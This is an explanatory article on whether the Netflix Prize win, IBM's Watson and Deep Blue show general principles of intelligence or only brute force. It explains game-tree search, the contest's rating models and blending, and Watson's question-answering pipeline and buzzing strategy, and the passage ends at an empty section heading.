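# Did IBM Watson and the Netflix Prize show general principles of intelligence, or only scale and brute force?

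## What does it mean to say that an AI success was "brute force"?

The Netflix Prize and IBM's Watson were two of the best-known successes of artificial intelligence (AI) around 2010. Critics complained that wins like these came from brute force, meaning that the builders succeeded by using much more computation, data or engineering labour, not by finding a better idea. On that view, neither win brought AI closer to general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

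The Netflix Prize was a public contest to predict how people would rate films. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, opened it on 2 October 2006 by releasing about 100 million one-to-five-star ratings from some 480,000 customers. It offered a million dollars to the first team whose predictions had 10 per cent less error than those of Netflix's own system. By Netflix's count, more than 40,000 teams entered. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three former rivals, submitted the winning entry on 26 July 2009, with an improvement of 10.06 per cent. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), winning proved impossible without combining the results of many prediction methods.

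Watson was a question-answering computer that David Ferrucci's team at IBM built to play Jeopardy, an American television quiz full of puns and indirect clues. Its opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more than $3 million, according to PBS's *Watson Wins* (2011). Information Today's *IBM's Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (2011) reports that their two games aired over three episodes from 14 to 16 February 2011. Watson won the million-dollar first prize. Wikipedia's *Watson (computer)* states that it had no internet connection during play and drew on 200 million stored pages.

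Henry Lieberman, an AI researcher at the MIT Media Laboratory, argued in MIT Technology Review's *A Worthwhile Contest for Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that science advances by learning general problem-solving principles, so a contest win matters only if it came from new principles. The article appeared the day Watson's first *Jeopardy!* episode aired. Lieberman said people can also win contests with "tricks or specialized techniques" that teach scientists nothing. He called Watson "a feat of engineering", mainly an attempt to make existing techniques work together, though he thought the attempt was healthy for the field. A blogger at The New Atlantis was harsher and described Watson as search-engine technology with some basic language processing added.

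### Three things that share one name

People call at least three different ways of getting a result "brute force", and an argument about one is often wrong about another.

In *exhaustive search*, a program works through an enormous number of possibilities and keeps the best. This approach relies on computation, most of it done while the program is running.

*Piled-up engineering* means building many components, tuning each by hand for the task, and combining them. The main resource it uses is skilled labour. Lieberman's remark about Watson is a complaint about this kind of brute force.

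*Scaling* means giving a learning method a larger model, more data and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system) while keeping the method much the same. Few people had this in mind in 2011. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalls that progress then seemed to depend on better algorithms, and that he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. His view changed with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI described in 2020, because it suggested that simply training a larger model would improve performance on many practical tasks.

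A single system can mix all three. Whether "brute force" fits, and in which sense, is therefore a separate factual question for the Netflix winner, Watson and the large language models of the 2020s.

### Deep Blue, the standard example of search

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in New York in May 1997. IBM's own history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, credits its skill to "brute force computing power" and gives its speed as 200 million chess positions per second. Kasparov agreed about the method, writing in the New York Review of Books in 2010 that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

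A program of this kind starts from the position on the board and lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. The result is a branching structure, the game tree. At some depth the program has to stop, and there it gives each position a score with a formula called an evaluation function, high if the position looks good for the program and low if it looks bad. It then works back up the tree, on the assumption that each side will choose what is best for itself. If e(p) is the evaluation of position p, the value V(p) follows from three rules:

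- V(p) = e(p), if p lies at the depth limit.
- V(p) = the largest V among the positions one move on, if it is the program's turn.
- V(p) = the smallest V among the positions one move on, if it is the opponent's turn.

Suppose the program can play A or B. The possible replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −5, and the replies to B lead to +1 and 0. A competent opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0. The program therefore plays B, even though A could lead to the highest score.

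The tree is too large to search in full. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side means 35 to the power 12, or about 3.4 billion billion final positions. Even at Deep Blue's speed, that would take more than 500 years. Chess programs shorten the search with a method called alpha-beta pruning. In the example, once the program has valued B at 0 and found the reply to A that leads to −5, it can ignore every other reply to A, since none of them can make A better than B. If the program always considered the best moves first, pruning would cut the 500 years to about 18 seconds. Real programs do worse than that, but the saving is still vast. It comes from an idea that applies to any game in which two players take turns and both can see the whole position.

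"Exhaustive" is therefore a loose word for what Deep Blue did. It skipped most of the tree and, from an ordinary position, never searched close to the end of the game. Kasparov puts the number of legal chess positions at 10 to the power 40, which would take over a trillion trillion years to visit at 200 million a second. Checkers is a purer case of exhaustive search. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (Hayes, 2012) describes how Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta, which built the checkers program Chinook, worked out in 2007 that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw. By then their database held the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, almost 40 trillion of them.

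Because the search stopped before the end of the game, Deep Blue depended on its evaluation function, which its programmers built by hand. They chose which features of a position mattered, such as the material on each side or the safety of the king, and gave each a numerical weight. They put much of this knowledge into custom chips that could each examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

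Speed alone had not been enough. In February 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 games to 2 while examining 100 million positions per second. Halfhill, in *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, estimated this as a 33-million-to-1 advantage over the human player. For the rematch IBM doubled the processing power, improved the evaluation function and the endgame databases, hired more grandmasters as advisers, and made it possible to adjust the evaluation between games. Because IBM made these changes together, the two matches cannot show how much of the turnaround came from speed and how much from chess knowledge. Deep Blue relied mostly on search, but also on a fair amount of accumulated engineering.

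Later programs needed far less hardware than Deep Blue. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so they can be compared with it only through human champions and ratings. In late 2006 a commercial program, Deep Fritz, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2, as FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records. ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* puts its speed during one game of the match at about 9.5 million positions per second on a single server, roughly a twentieth of Deep Blue's. Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, had suggested in 1999 that a desktop computer might be able to beat the world champion with a chip that reached 30 million positions per second, more than three times Deep Fritz's speed.

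*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment, tried to measure the difference that software had made to computer chess. It ran 10,000 simulated games between Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, and older programs or slowed-down copies of itself, limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. By this estimate, Stockfish would have matched Kasparov's rating on a desktop computer sold in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win. The exact year is doubtful because the test did not reduce memory to 1994 levels. The general finding is more reliable, because better software cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000. In 1997 only a supercomputer could play at this level, partly because nobody had yet found the better methods.

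### Training, testing and general ability

Deep Blue's makers wrote most of its chess knowledge themselves. A learning system gets its knowledge from examples, called its *training data*. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs fit the examples well. A good fit doesn't show that the system will work on new examples, because it could have stored every example it was trained on. Researchers therefore judge the system on examples kept out of training, called the *test data*.

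Repeated testing can spoil even this safeguard, so Netflix withheld about 2.8 million ratings and split them into two halves without revealing which was which. Contestants saw their score on one half after each submission, but the other half decided the prize. *Thanks and Congratulations* (2009), from a contestant's blog called Just a guy in a garage, explains that otherwise a team could use its reported scores to tune its entry to those particular ratings, an error known as overfitting. The precaution affected the final result. The Ensemble finished 0.0001 ahead of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the half used for reported scores, but the two teams tied on the other half to the four decimal places that the rules allowed. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

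The rival's name is also a technical term. An *ensemble*, or blend, is a system that combines the outputs of many separate models into one answer. If one model predicts that a viewer will give a film 3 stars, another predicts 4, and the viewer's real opinion is 3.6, the average of 3.5 is closer than either prediction. Averaging helps only when the models make different mistakes.

*Generalisation* is good performance on cases unlike those a system was built or trained on. An ordinary test set measures only a mild form of it, so a system can pass a fair test and still be useless on slightly different cases. Netflix's hidden ratings were new, and somewhat more recent than most of the training data, but they came from the same service and used the same scale. When Netflix awarded the prize, it announced a second contest, about customers who rarely or never rate films, which it called a "much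 harder problem".

It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of success a system has achieved. Watson responded correctly to a clue about something on the wall that is right twice a day even when broken. Hayes wondered whether it had reasoned about 12-hour clocks or just found the phrase in a list of riddles, and he said he could not tell even after reading Ferrucci's account of the design. Only the reasoning would carry over to a clue that nobody had written before.

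A system has *narrow* ability if it does one task or a small family of tasks, however well. Deep Blue could not have played checkers without new programming. *General* ability covers many tasks, including ones the designers did not foresee. Hayes quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, complaining in the 1990s that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

### Why it matters how a system won

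A general principle is a method that works on many different problems without people rebuilding it for each one. If a win comes from such a method, we can expect it to succeed on other problems and say roughly which ones. A win that came from years of effort on a single task suggests only that a similar effort might succeed on another task. After the Jeopardy match, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) reported that people he had spoken to around MIT questioned whether Watson was really a general question-answering system or had been a "highly-optimized Jeopardy machine" from the start.

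Chabris, writing about the 1997 match, thought it irrelevant whether intelligent behaviour came from intuition or from "mere 'brute force' computation". He believed that chess masters who saw Deep Blue's two wins without the players' names would have taken the computer for the grandmaster. That is a fair point about whether Deep Blue's play was intelligent, but it doesn't help predict what else a system could learn to do, since two systems can play identical chess and differ completely in that respect.

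A brute-force method can still be general, because brute force describes the resources used to get a result, while generality describes where the method works. Hayes points out that methods like Chinook's proved productive in bioinformatics and optimisation, although chess researchers who had tried to build in human knowledge dismissed search as "not a general strategy", according to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Deep Blue's search method could be used for other games with exact rules, though its hand-made judgements about king safety could not. Lieberman thought that a Watson victory might support Minsky's theory that intelligence consists in having many different ways of solving problems and knowing which to use. If so, the way Watson combined its parts could be the general principle, even though every part was old.

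Aaronson saw the complaint as a reason for optimism. If hardware was the reason nobody could have built Watson in 2000, he wrote, that was "great news for the prospects of AI", because it suggested that the obstacle had been a shortage of computing power and memory, which engineers know how to supply, rather than a basic ignorance of how minds work. But when asked whether Watson had changed his forecast for the singularity, the point at which machines would far outrun human intelligence, he joked that he had lowered it from about 5,000 years to about 4,000.

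## What won the Netflix Prize?

The three teams that merged into BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos each published a report on their part of the winning entry, with separate scores for most of the components. Readers can work out from these scores how much of the improvement came from good individual models and how much from combining them.

### The data and the target

Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. If every customer had rated every film, there would have been more than 8.5 billion ratings, so almost 99 per cent of the table was empty. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) reports that the average customer had rated about 200 films, but the most common number was 19. Customers who rated few films made up a larger share of the hidden ratings than of the training data, which made the hidden ratings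 harder to predict.

Netflix scored each entry by its root mean squared error (RMSE). For N hidden ratings, where r is the real rating and p the prediction:

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (p − r)² )

Because the errors are squared, RMSE weighs large mistakes more heavily than small ones. Three predictions that miss by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars have an average error of 1 star but an RMSE of 1.22. Feuerverger and colleagues report an RMSE of 1.0540 for a program that predicts each film's average rating for everybody. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, had an RMSE of 0.9514.

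Both figures refer to the quiz set, the half of the hidden ratings used for reported scores. The other half, the test set, decided the prize. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, so a team needed 0.8572 or less to win. The rest of this section gives quiz scores, for which a 10 per cent improvement meant an RMSE of 0.8563.

### Averages, habits and dates

The simplest useful model starts with the average of all ratings and adjusts it for the film and the customer, ignoring what kinds of film the customer likes. Koren (2009) calls it a baseline predictor in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* and gives an example. Suppose the average rating is 3.7 stars, the film Titanic usually gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a customer named Joe usually gives 0.3 stars less than the average customer. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of Titanic is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3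 = 3.9 stars.

The adjustments are hard to estimate for films and customers with few ratings. In the simplest version, Koren added up how far a film's ratings lay above or below the overall average, then divided by the number of ratings plus 25. A film with five ratings, all one star above average, gets an adjustment of 5/30, or 0.17 stars, while a film with 5,000 such ratings gets almost the full star. Nearly every model in the contest used this practice of pulling uncertain estimates towards zero, known as regularisation.

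Koren then let the adjustments change over time. Each film had a separate adjustment for each of 30 periods of about ten weeks. A customer's adjustment could drift gradually or jump for a single day, because the ratings that one person enters on the same day tend to cluster around one value. The cause may be a mood, or another member of the household using the account. An adjustment for one past day can't directly help predict ratings on a future day, but it keeps a day of unusually high ratings from distorting the estimate of that customer's lasting habits. With these effects, and an allowance for how widely each customer spreads their ratings, the baseline reached 0.9555, almost level with Cinematch.

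Martin Piotte and Martin Chabbert, the two members of the team Pragmatic Theory, noticed that the number of films a customer rated on the same day, which they called the frequency, helps predict ratings. When Koren let each film's adjustment depend on the frequency, the error of his baseline fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278.

Nobody established why this works. In *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Piotte and Chabbert (2009) suspect that people rate a film differently just after watching it than they do months or years later. Someone who rates many films in one day, as one customer in the data did with 5,446, must have seen some of them long before.

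Koren's explanation is that customers choose different kinds of films to rate in a long session. People who loved a popular film remember it and list it among their favourites, while many who disliked it have forgotten it. Its ratings from long sessions are therefore high, although nobody's taste has changed. A notoriously bad film shows the opposite pattern, because the people who hated it are the ones who remember it. Consistent with this explanation, frequency helps when Koren attaches it to films but not to customers, and most of the benefit disappears in models that also represent individual taste. In one of those models, it cut the error by only 0.0015, compared with 0.0277 in the baseline.

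The two explanations lead to different advice. Koren thinks that if he is right, a recommender should remove the effect as noise, whereas Piotte and Chabbert put frequency first among the innovations they would use in a real service. In either case, Koren's baseline beat Netflix's system by 2.5 per cent without representing which films suit which person, so it could not have produced personal recommendations. Some of the accuracy that the contest rewarded came from patterns in how people use a rating page.

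### Matrix factorisation

To represent taste, the leading teams relied above all on matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each customer and each film. The numbers in a film's list measure its qualities, and the matching numbers in a customer's list measure how much that person likes those qualities. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and adds the result to the baseline:

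prediction = baseline + (q₁ × p₁) + (q₂ × p₂) + … + (q_f × p_f)

Here q is the film's list, p is the customer's list, and f is the number of factors. Suppose there are two factors, roughly romance and action. If Titanic has the values 0.8 and 0.1, and Joe has −0.5 and 0.6, the sum of the products is −0.40 + 0.06 = −0.34. This lowers Joe's predicted rating from 3.9 to 3.56 stars.

No person decides what the factors mean. The program starts with arbitrary numbers, takes one known rating at a time, and slightly adjusts the numbers for that film and customer to reduce the error in the predicted rating. Koren's models typically went through all the ratings about 40 times. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) notes that some of the resulting factors correspond to recognisable qualities, such as comedy versus drama, but others have no meaning that people can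 identify.

A model with 200 factors has almost 100 million numbers to learn, about as many as there are ratings. Without some restraint, it could fit the training data closely and predict badly. In its basic form, training therefore minimises

Σ (r − prediction)² + λ × (the sum of the squares of all the learned numbers),

where λ sets how strongly the method penalises large values. A customer with few ratings ends up with numbers close to zero, and the prediction stays close to the baseline.

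Koren's strongest models added two sources of information. One was time, so a customer's list of numbers could drift or change for a day, as the baseline adjustments could. The other was which films a customer had rated, whatever the scores. Bell and colleagues give the example of someone who has rated many fantasy films and will probably like The Lord of the Rings, even if they gave the others fairly low ratings. This information has no gaps, because every customer either has or has not rated each film. Koren's best factor model reached an RMSE of 0.8762.

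### Models that make different mistakes

Factor models are poor at detecting strong links among a few closely related films, such as the three parts of The Lord of the Rings. An older technique, the neighbourhood model, handles these well. To predict a customer's rating of Saving Private Ryan, it finds films that tend to get similar ratings from the same people, perhaps other war films or other films by Steven Spielberg, and takes a weighted average of the customer's ratings of those films. Koren's version gave less weight to a link between two ratings if the customer had entered them far apart in time. Together with his improved baseline, this reduced the neighbourhood model's error from 0.9002 to 0.8870.

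The teams also used restricted Boltzmann machines, which are small neural networks with two layers. The visible layer represents a customer's ratings, and the hidden layer represents patterns that emerge in training. Connections run between the layers but not within them, hence "restricted". To make a prediction, the program uses the customer's known ratings to calculate how likely each hidden unit is to be on. It then works back from the hidden units to the probability of each star value for a film the customer has not rated. For film i and k stars, that probability is proportional to

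exp( b_ik + Σ_j h_j × W_ijk ),

where h_j is 1 if hidden unit j is on and 0 if it is off, W_ijk is the strength of a connection, and b_ik reflects how often the film gets k stars in general. Koren improved the method by adding terms for the customer, the day and the frequency. His best machine of this kind scored 0.8928. That was worse than his factor models, but it made different errors, so it was still useful in a blend.

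### How the blending worked

A simple blend multiplies each model's prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Contestants set the weights using the probe set, 1,408,395 ratings in the training data that Netflix had marked as similar to the hidden ones. A team trained its models without the probe set, used them to predict the ratings in that set, and calculated the weights that gave the blend the lowest error.

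The benefit depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If two models have the same RMSE, s, and no general tendency to predict too high or too low, their plain average has an RMSE of

s × √( (1 + ρ) / 2 ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With s = 0.90 and ρ = 0.95, the average scores 0.889. With ρ = 1 there is no gain at all. Errors in the contest overlapped heavily, partly because people don't rate consistently and no model can predict their whims. A team therefore needed many models to gain a little.

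BigChaos, the team of Andreas Töscher and Michael Jahrer, took this reasoning further in the autumn of 2008. Until then, contestants had mostly made each model as accurate as possible and blended the results afterwards. Töscher and Jahrer instead trained models one after another, and stopped training each one when its blend with all the earlier models was most accurate. They trained many models past the point where each was most accurate on its own, because the blend's error was still falling.

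The weights can differ between customers, because some models do better on customers with few ratings and others on customers with many. Boosted decision trees can adjust the weights in this way. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer has rated more than 50 films, and gives an answer for each group. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. The winners also used neural networks, which were more accurate, to blend the models, and then combined the resulting blends.

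For the final combination the team used a trick that depended on the contest's scoring. To calculate the best weights for the quiz set directly, one needs to know the sum of x × y for each model, where x is the prediction and y the hidden rating. Algebra gives

Σ xy = ½ × ( Σ x² + Σ y² − Σ (y − x)² ).

The team knew its own predictions, so it could calculate the first sum. It could estimate the second from what Netflix had disclosed about the spread of the quiz ratings, and it got the third from the RMSE that Netflix returned for each submission. This let the team tune its weights to ratings it had never seen. A company that holds its customers' ratings doesn't need this method, because it can calculate the weights directly.

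Such tuning risks overfitting the quiz set. Töscher and colleagues estimated that with 800 sets of predictions the quiz score would look better than the test score by about 0.0007, and they reduced the risk by penalising large weights. The elaborate blend improved on Cinematch by 10.09 per cent on the quiz set and 10.06 per cent on the test set, so it worked almost as well on ratings it had not been tuned to.

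### Where the ten points came from

The table converts the main quiz scores into percentage improvements over Cinematch, using (0.9514 − RMSE) / 0.9514.

| System | RMSE | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0 |
| Baseline with time effects | 0.9555 | −0.4% |
| Baseline with time effects and frequency | 0.9278 | 2.5% |
| Best restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.8928 | 6.2% |
| Best neighbourhood model | 0.8870 | 6.8% |
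| Best factor model | 0.8762 | 7.9% |
| Boosted trees blending 24 predictors | 0.8664 | 8.9% |
| Boosted trees blending 454 predictors | 0.8603 | 9.6% |
| Final blend | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

One model provided about 7.9 of the 10 points. A blend of 24 predictors, including a smaller version of that model, did 1 point better, and the hundreds of predictors added after that contributed little more than another point. We can't tell from these later gains how much the number of predictors alone helped, because the 24 came only from BellKor, while the 454 came from all three teams, each with its own ideas. The final blend also used better blending methods.

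Better modelling could replace a large blend. In 2007 BellKor won a $50,000 progress prize with a combination of 107 sets of predictions that scored 0.8712. Two years later Piotte and Chabbert scored 0.8713 with a factor model whose output they corrected with a neighbourhood model. This was not strictly a single model, but it was far simpler than the 2007 entry. Bell and colleagues had themselves said of that entry that relatively few methods produced the biggest gains, and that a few well-chosen ones would make an excellent practical system.

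Still, nobody could have won the million dollars that way, because the best factor model fell about two points short. The last points were by far the hardest to gain. *Creativity Helps Influence Prediction Precision*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, reports that a few teams had improved on Cinematch by 5 per cent by December 2006, two months into the contest. The second 5 per cent took until June 2009. Koren writes that by the final month new discoveries about the data had become rare, and the team turned to blending as a safer way to gain a little more.

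Accounts of the winning entry differ widely on the number of models because they count different things. The final weighted sum combined about 820 sets of predictions, many of which were themselves blends. The figure of 454 refers to the predictors that the team could use in its more complicated blends because it had matching predictions for them on the probe set and the hidden ratings. Töscher and colleagues also found that 18 of the results were enough to pass the 10 per cent mark, though 11 of those were blends of many predictors.

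The 820 sets of predictions came from many variations of a handful of basic approaches, so none of these figures is a count of distinct methods. Six of Koren's entries, for instance, are the same factor model with different numbers of factors and lengths of training.

### Was it computation, data or labour?

Computing power explains little of the result. Koren praises Netflix for releasing a dataset large enough to be realistic but small enough for anyone with an ordinary PC to compete, and the ratings just fitted in the main memory of a typical laptop. BigChaos did use a cluster of 34 computers, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, to train 34 copies of a model on different parts of the data, but this took a lot of computation and produced only 10 predictors.

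Larger models also brought quickly diminishing returns. In one version of Koren's factor model, going from 20 factors to 200 cut the error by 0.0100, from 0.8914 to 0.8814, but with 500 factors the error was 0.8815. His most accurate version kept improving, from 0.8777 with 200 factors to 0.8769 with 500 and 0.8762 with 2,000, but this tenfold increase cut the error by only 0.0015. Improving what the model represented, chiefly by accounting for day-to-day changes and frequency, cut the error by 0.0037 at 200 factors, though this also added many numbers to learn.

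The amount of data cannot explain the winners' lead over Cinematch, because Netflix set the benchmark by fitting Cinematch to the same ratings, not to its full database of more than 1.9 billion. Data did affect what everyone in the contest could achieve. Netflix supplied several orders of magnitude more than machine-learning researchers usually had, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an article from the California Institute of Technology. When BigChaos retrained its models with the probe set included, which added about 1.4 per cent more ratings, the error fell by 0.003 to 0.009. Those ratings were unusually valuable because they resembled the hidden ones.

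Anand Rajaraman, who taught data mining at Stanford, made a bolder case for data in a 2008 blog post, *More Data Usually Beats Better Algorithms*. He compared two teams of students who had tried the Netflix problem. One team designed a very sophisticated algorithm for Netflix's ratings. The other used a very simple algorithm but added film genres from the Internet Movie Database. It did much better and came close to the best results on the leaderboard. Rajaraman concluded that adding independent data usually beats designing better algorithms. He gave no scores, and with only two student projects, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the genres and how much from the students' skill.

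The top teams' experience did not support him. Netflix allowed outside data, but Feuerverger and colleagues report that none of the leading contestants used any. Some had tried it, but it did not reduce their errors, with the possible exception of more exact release dates. A likely reason is that 100 million ratings already contain the same information. If the same people like the same westerns, a factor model can group those films without a genre label. In a later experiment with descriptive data on the contest's films, even ten ratings of a new film were more useful for prediction than its description.

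Rajaraman's doubts about sophisticated algorithms were closer to the truth. The winners gained a great deal from information that was in the dataset from the start, such as the dates, which Cinematch did not use. Koren concluded that accounting for time can improve accuracy more than using a more complex learning algorithm. In a survey of these methods, Koren and Bell likewise rate finding all the signals in the data as at least as important as improving the models. This progress came from understanding how people rate films, not from more data or a new general theory of learning.

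The charge of brute force best fits the teams' labour. Piotte and Chabbert describe their strategy as "try anything and everything", and admit that some of their predictors had no proper theoretical basis. BigChaos tested the average length of the titles a customer had rated and the percentage of those titles that contained a number, and used both in its models. The teams tuned hundreds of settings, some by hand and some by automatic search. Piotte and Chabbert considered the whole solution impractical for a commercial service, and Netflix never deployed it.

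Even the simple methods took many people a long time to tune. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, traced the published scores for plain matrix factorisation, without time effects or other additions. An early version by a contestant using the name Simon Funk had an RMSE of about 0.93 on the probe set, equivalent to roughly 0.923 on the quiz set. Later teams reduced the same basic model's RMSE to 0.8985. By these figures, better training and settings alone raised its improvement over Cinematch from about 3 per cent to 5.6 per cent.

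Researchers had spent five years reporting new methods that easily beat matrix factorisation on MovieLens 10M, another public collection of film ratings. Earlier papers had reported errors (RMSE) of 0.8256 and 0.803 for the old method, but Rendle and colleagues ran it more carefully and got 0.7720. A version that averages over many plausible sets of factors scored 0.7633, just ahead of the best new method at 0.7634. When they added time and the record of who had rated what, as the Netflix contestants had done, the error fell to 0.7485. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with more tuning. But the main ideas behind the Netflix models worked on ratings from a different service, even after researchers had spent a decade trying to replace them.

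## What made Watson win at Jeopardy?

Like the winning Netflix entry, Watson combined the results of many imperfect programs, but its task was far more varied. A Netflix entry always predicted a rating, while a Jeopardy clue could ask for a chess move, a country or a pair of rhyming words. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) examined 20,000 clues and found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "film" or "maneuver". The 200 most common words covered less than half the clues, so IBM could not win by preparing a database for each popular subject.

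The rules also make guessing risky. In each of the two main rounds, contestants choose from a board of 30 clues in six categories. After the host reads a clue aloud, the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance to answer. Contestants therefore need to judge within seconds how likely they are to be right. For Watson's games, IBM and the producers left out clues that used pictures or sound or that the host had to explain.

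### One clue, step by step

IBM built Watson on DeepQA, a question-answering architecture that worked in stages. In their paper, Ferrucci and colleagues use the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" as one example.

The first stage was question analysis, in which programs worked out the grammar of the clue and picked out names, dates and relations between things. They also identified the focus, the part of the clue that the answer would replace. Here the focus is "He", because putting "Nixon" in its place makes a complete statement. Other programs recognised puzzles and split clues that contained more than one question. For example, "It's where Pele stores his ball", from a category of rhymes, needs a word for the ball and a word for the storage place, which together make "soccer locker".

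Several search engines then looked through Watson's stored text and databases, and other programs extracted candidate answers from the results. A candidate might be the title of a document or a name in a passage. This stage produced several hundred candidates, and IBM tuned it until the correct answer was among the top 250 for about 85 per cent of clues. If the correct answer was missing at this point, no later stage could supply it.

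Studying every candidate fully would have taken too long, so Watson first cut the number to about 100 with quick tests, such as estimating how likely a candidate was to be the right type of thing. It then ran a new search for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the search terms from the clue. One such search found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974".

More than 50 scoring programs assessed this kind of evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, and gave rare words more weight. Another looked for long matching sequences, such as the date. Both gave Ford almost the same score as Nixon, because the passage contains both names. A third compared the logical structure of the two sentences. The clue describes the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that person is Nixon, so this program scored Nixon higher than Ford.

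Some scorers used dates or geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A check on dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Another clue was "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". Bolivia scored higher on simple search because the news had often reported its border dispute with Chile. Watson ranked Argentina, the correct answer, above Bolivia because Argentina scored higher on location, supporting passages and source reliability.

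### How Watson decided whether to buzz

In the last stage, Watson merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. A statistical model then ranked the candidates and estimated the probability that the best one was correct. IBM had trained this model on old clues with known answers, so the weight of each score came from examples rather than a programmer's judgement. Different versions of the model handled different types of clue, because a score that helps with a factual question may be useless for a puzzle.

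Watson's learned weights resemble those used to blend models for the Netflix Prize. But Netflix contestants had to predict every rating, whereas Watson could skip clues, so it needed a reliable estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct.

*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that Watson normally buzzed if its confidence was at least 50 per cent. Many of the former contestants who played practice games against it thought this threshold was too low. At 50 per cent, an answer neither gains nor loses money on average, but staying silent gives the opponents a better chance to score.

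Suppose a contestant's confidence is c. Let G be the amount by which a correct answer raises the contestant's chance of winning the game, and let N be the change in that chance if the contestant stays silent. N is negative, because an opponent may score. A wrong answer costs about G and also leaves the clue to the opponents, which costs roughly another N. Buzzing is therefore worthwhile if

c × G + (1 − c) × (N − G) ≥ N,

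which simplifies to

c ≥ G / (2G − N).

For a $1,000 clue early in a game between average human players, simulations gave a G of 3.25 percentage points and an N of −0.96. The threshold is then 3.25 / 7.46, or about 44 per cent. The threshold could change sharply near the end of a game. In one case, with a single $2,000 clue left before the final round, it was 12 per cent if Watson's score was just below its leading opponent's $13,000 and 65 per cent if it was just above.

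IBM also used simulated games to improve Watson's bets and its choice of clues. In the simulations, Watson won 50 per cent of games with simple rules for these decisions and 70 per cent with the improved strategies. This gain had nothing to do with understanding language, since the simulator did not use the wording of the clues. Part of it came from information about where the show's producers tended to place Daily Doubles, hidden clues on which only one contestant can bet.

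### From 13 per cent to the level of champions

IBM tracked Watson's question answering with two measures. *Percent attempted* is the share of clues that a system chooses to answer, and *precision* is the share of those answers that are correct. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers the percent attempted but usually improves precision.

Suppose a system has the right answer to 40 clues out of 100 and attempts the 50 about which it is most confident. If its confidence estimates are perfect, those 50 include all 40 right answers and its precision is 80 per cent, but if the estimates are no better than chance, it gets about 20 of the 50 right and its precision is 40 per cent.

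Ferrucci and colleagues analysed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. Ken Jennings answered an average of 62 per cent of the clues during his winning streak and got 92 per cent of those right. These players could have attempted more clues, but an opponent sometimes buzzed first.

IBM's earlier question-answering system, PIQUANT, performed far below this level, although it had been among the best in a US government-backed evaluation. The table compares it with successive versions of DeepQA. The last row comes from *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013), which reports a test of the full system on 3,508 clues it had not seen.

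| System | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, September 2008 | 100% | above 50% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Full Watson system | 100% | 71.1% |

The rise from 13 to 85 per cent exaggerates the progress, because PIQUANT had to answer every clue, while DeepQA could skip the 30 per cent it was least confident about. When both systems answered every clue, precision rose from 13 to 71.1 per cent. Even this comparison favours DeepQA, because IBM spent only four weeks adapting PIQUANT to Jeopardy but several years building DeepQA.

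No single discovery explains the improvement. The team first spent many months adding published algorithms to a conventional question-answering system, with little effect. In late 2007 it adopted DeepQA, which allowed researchers to write scoring programs separately and used the statistical model to set the weight of each. Ferrucci and colleagues considered this way of combining techniques far more important than any one of Watson's 100 or more techniques.

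### No single part mattered much

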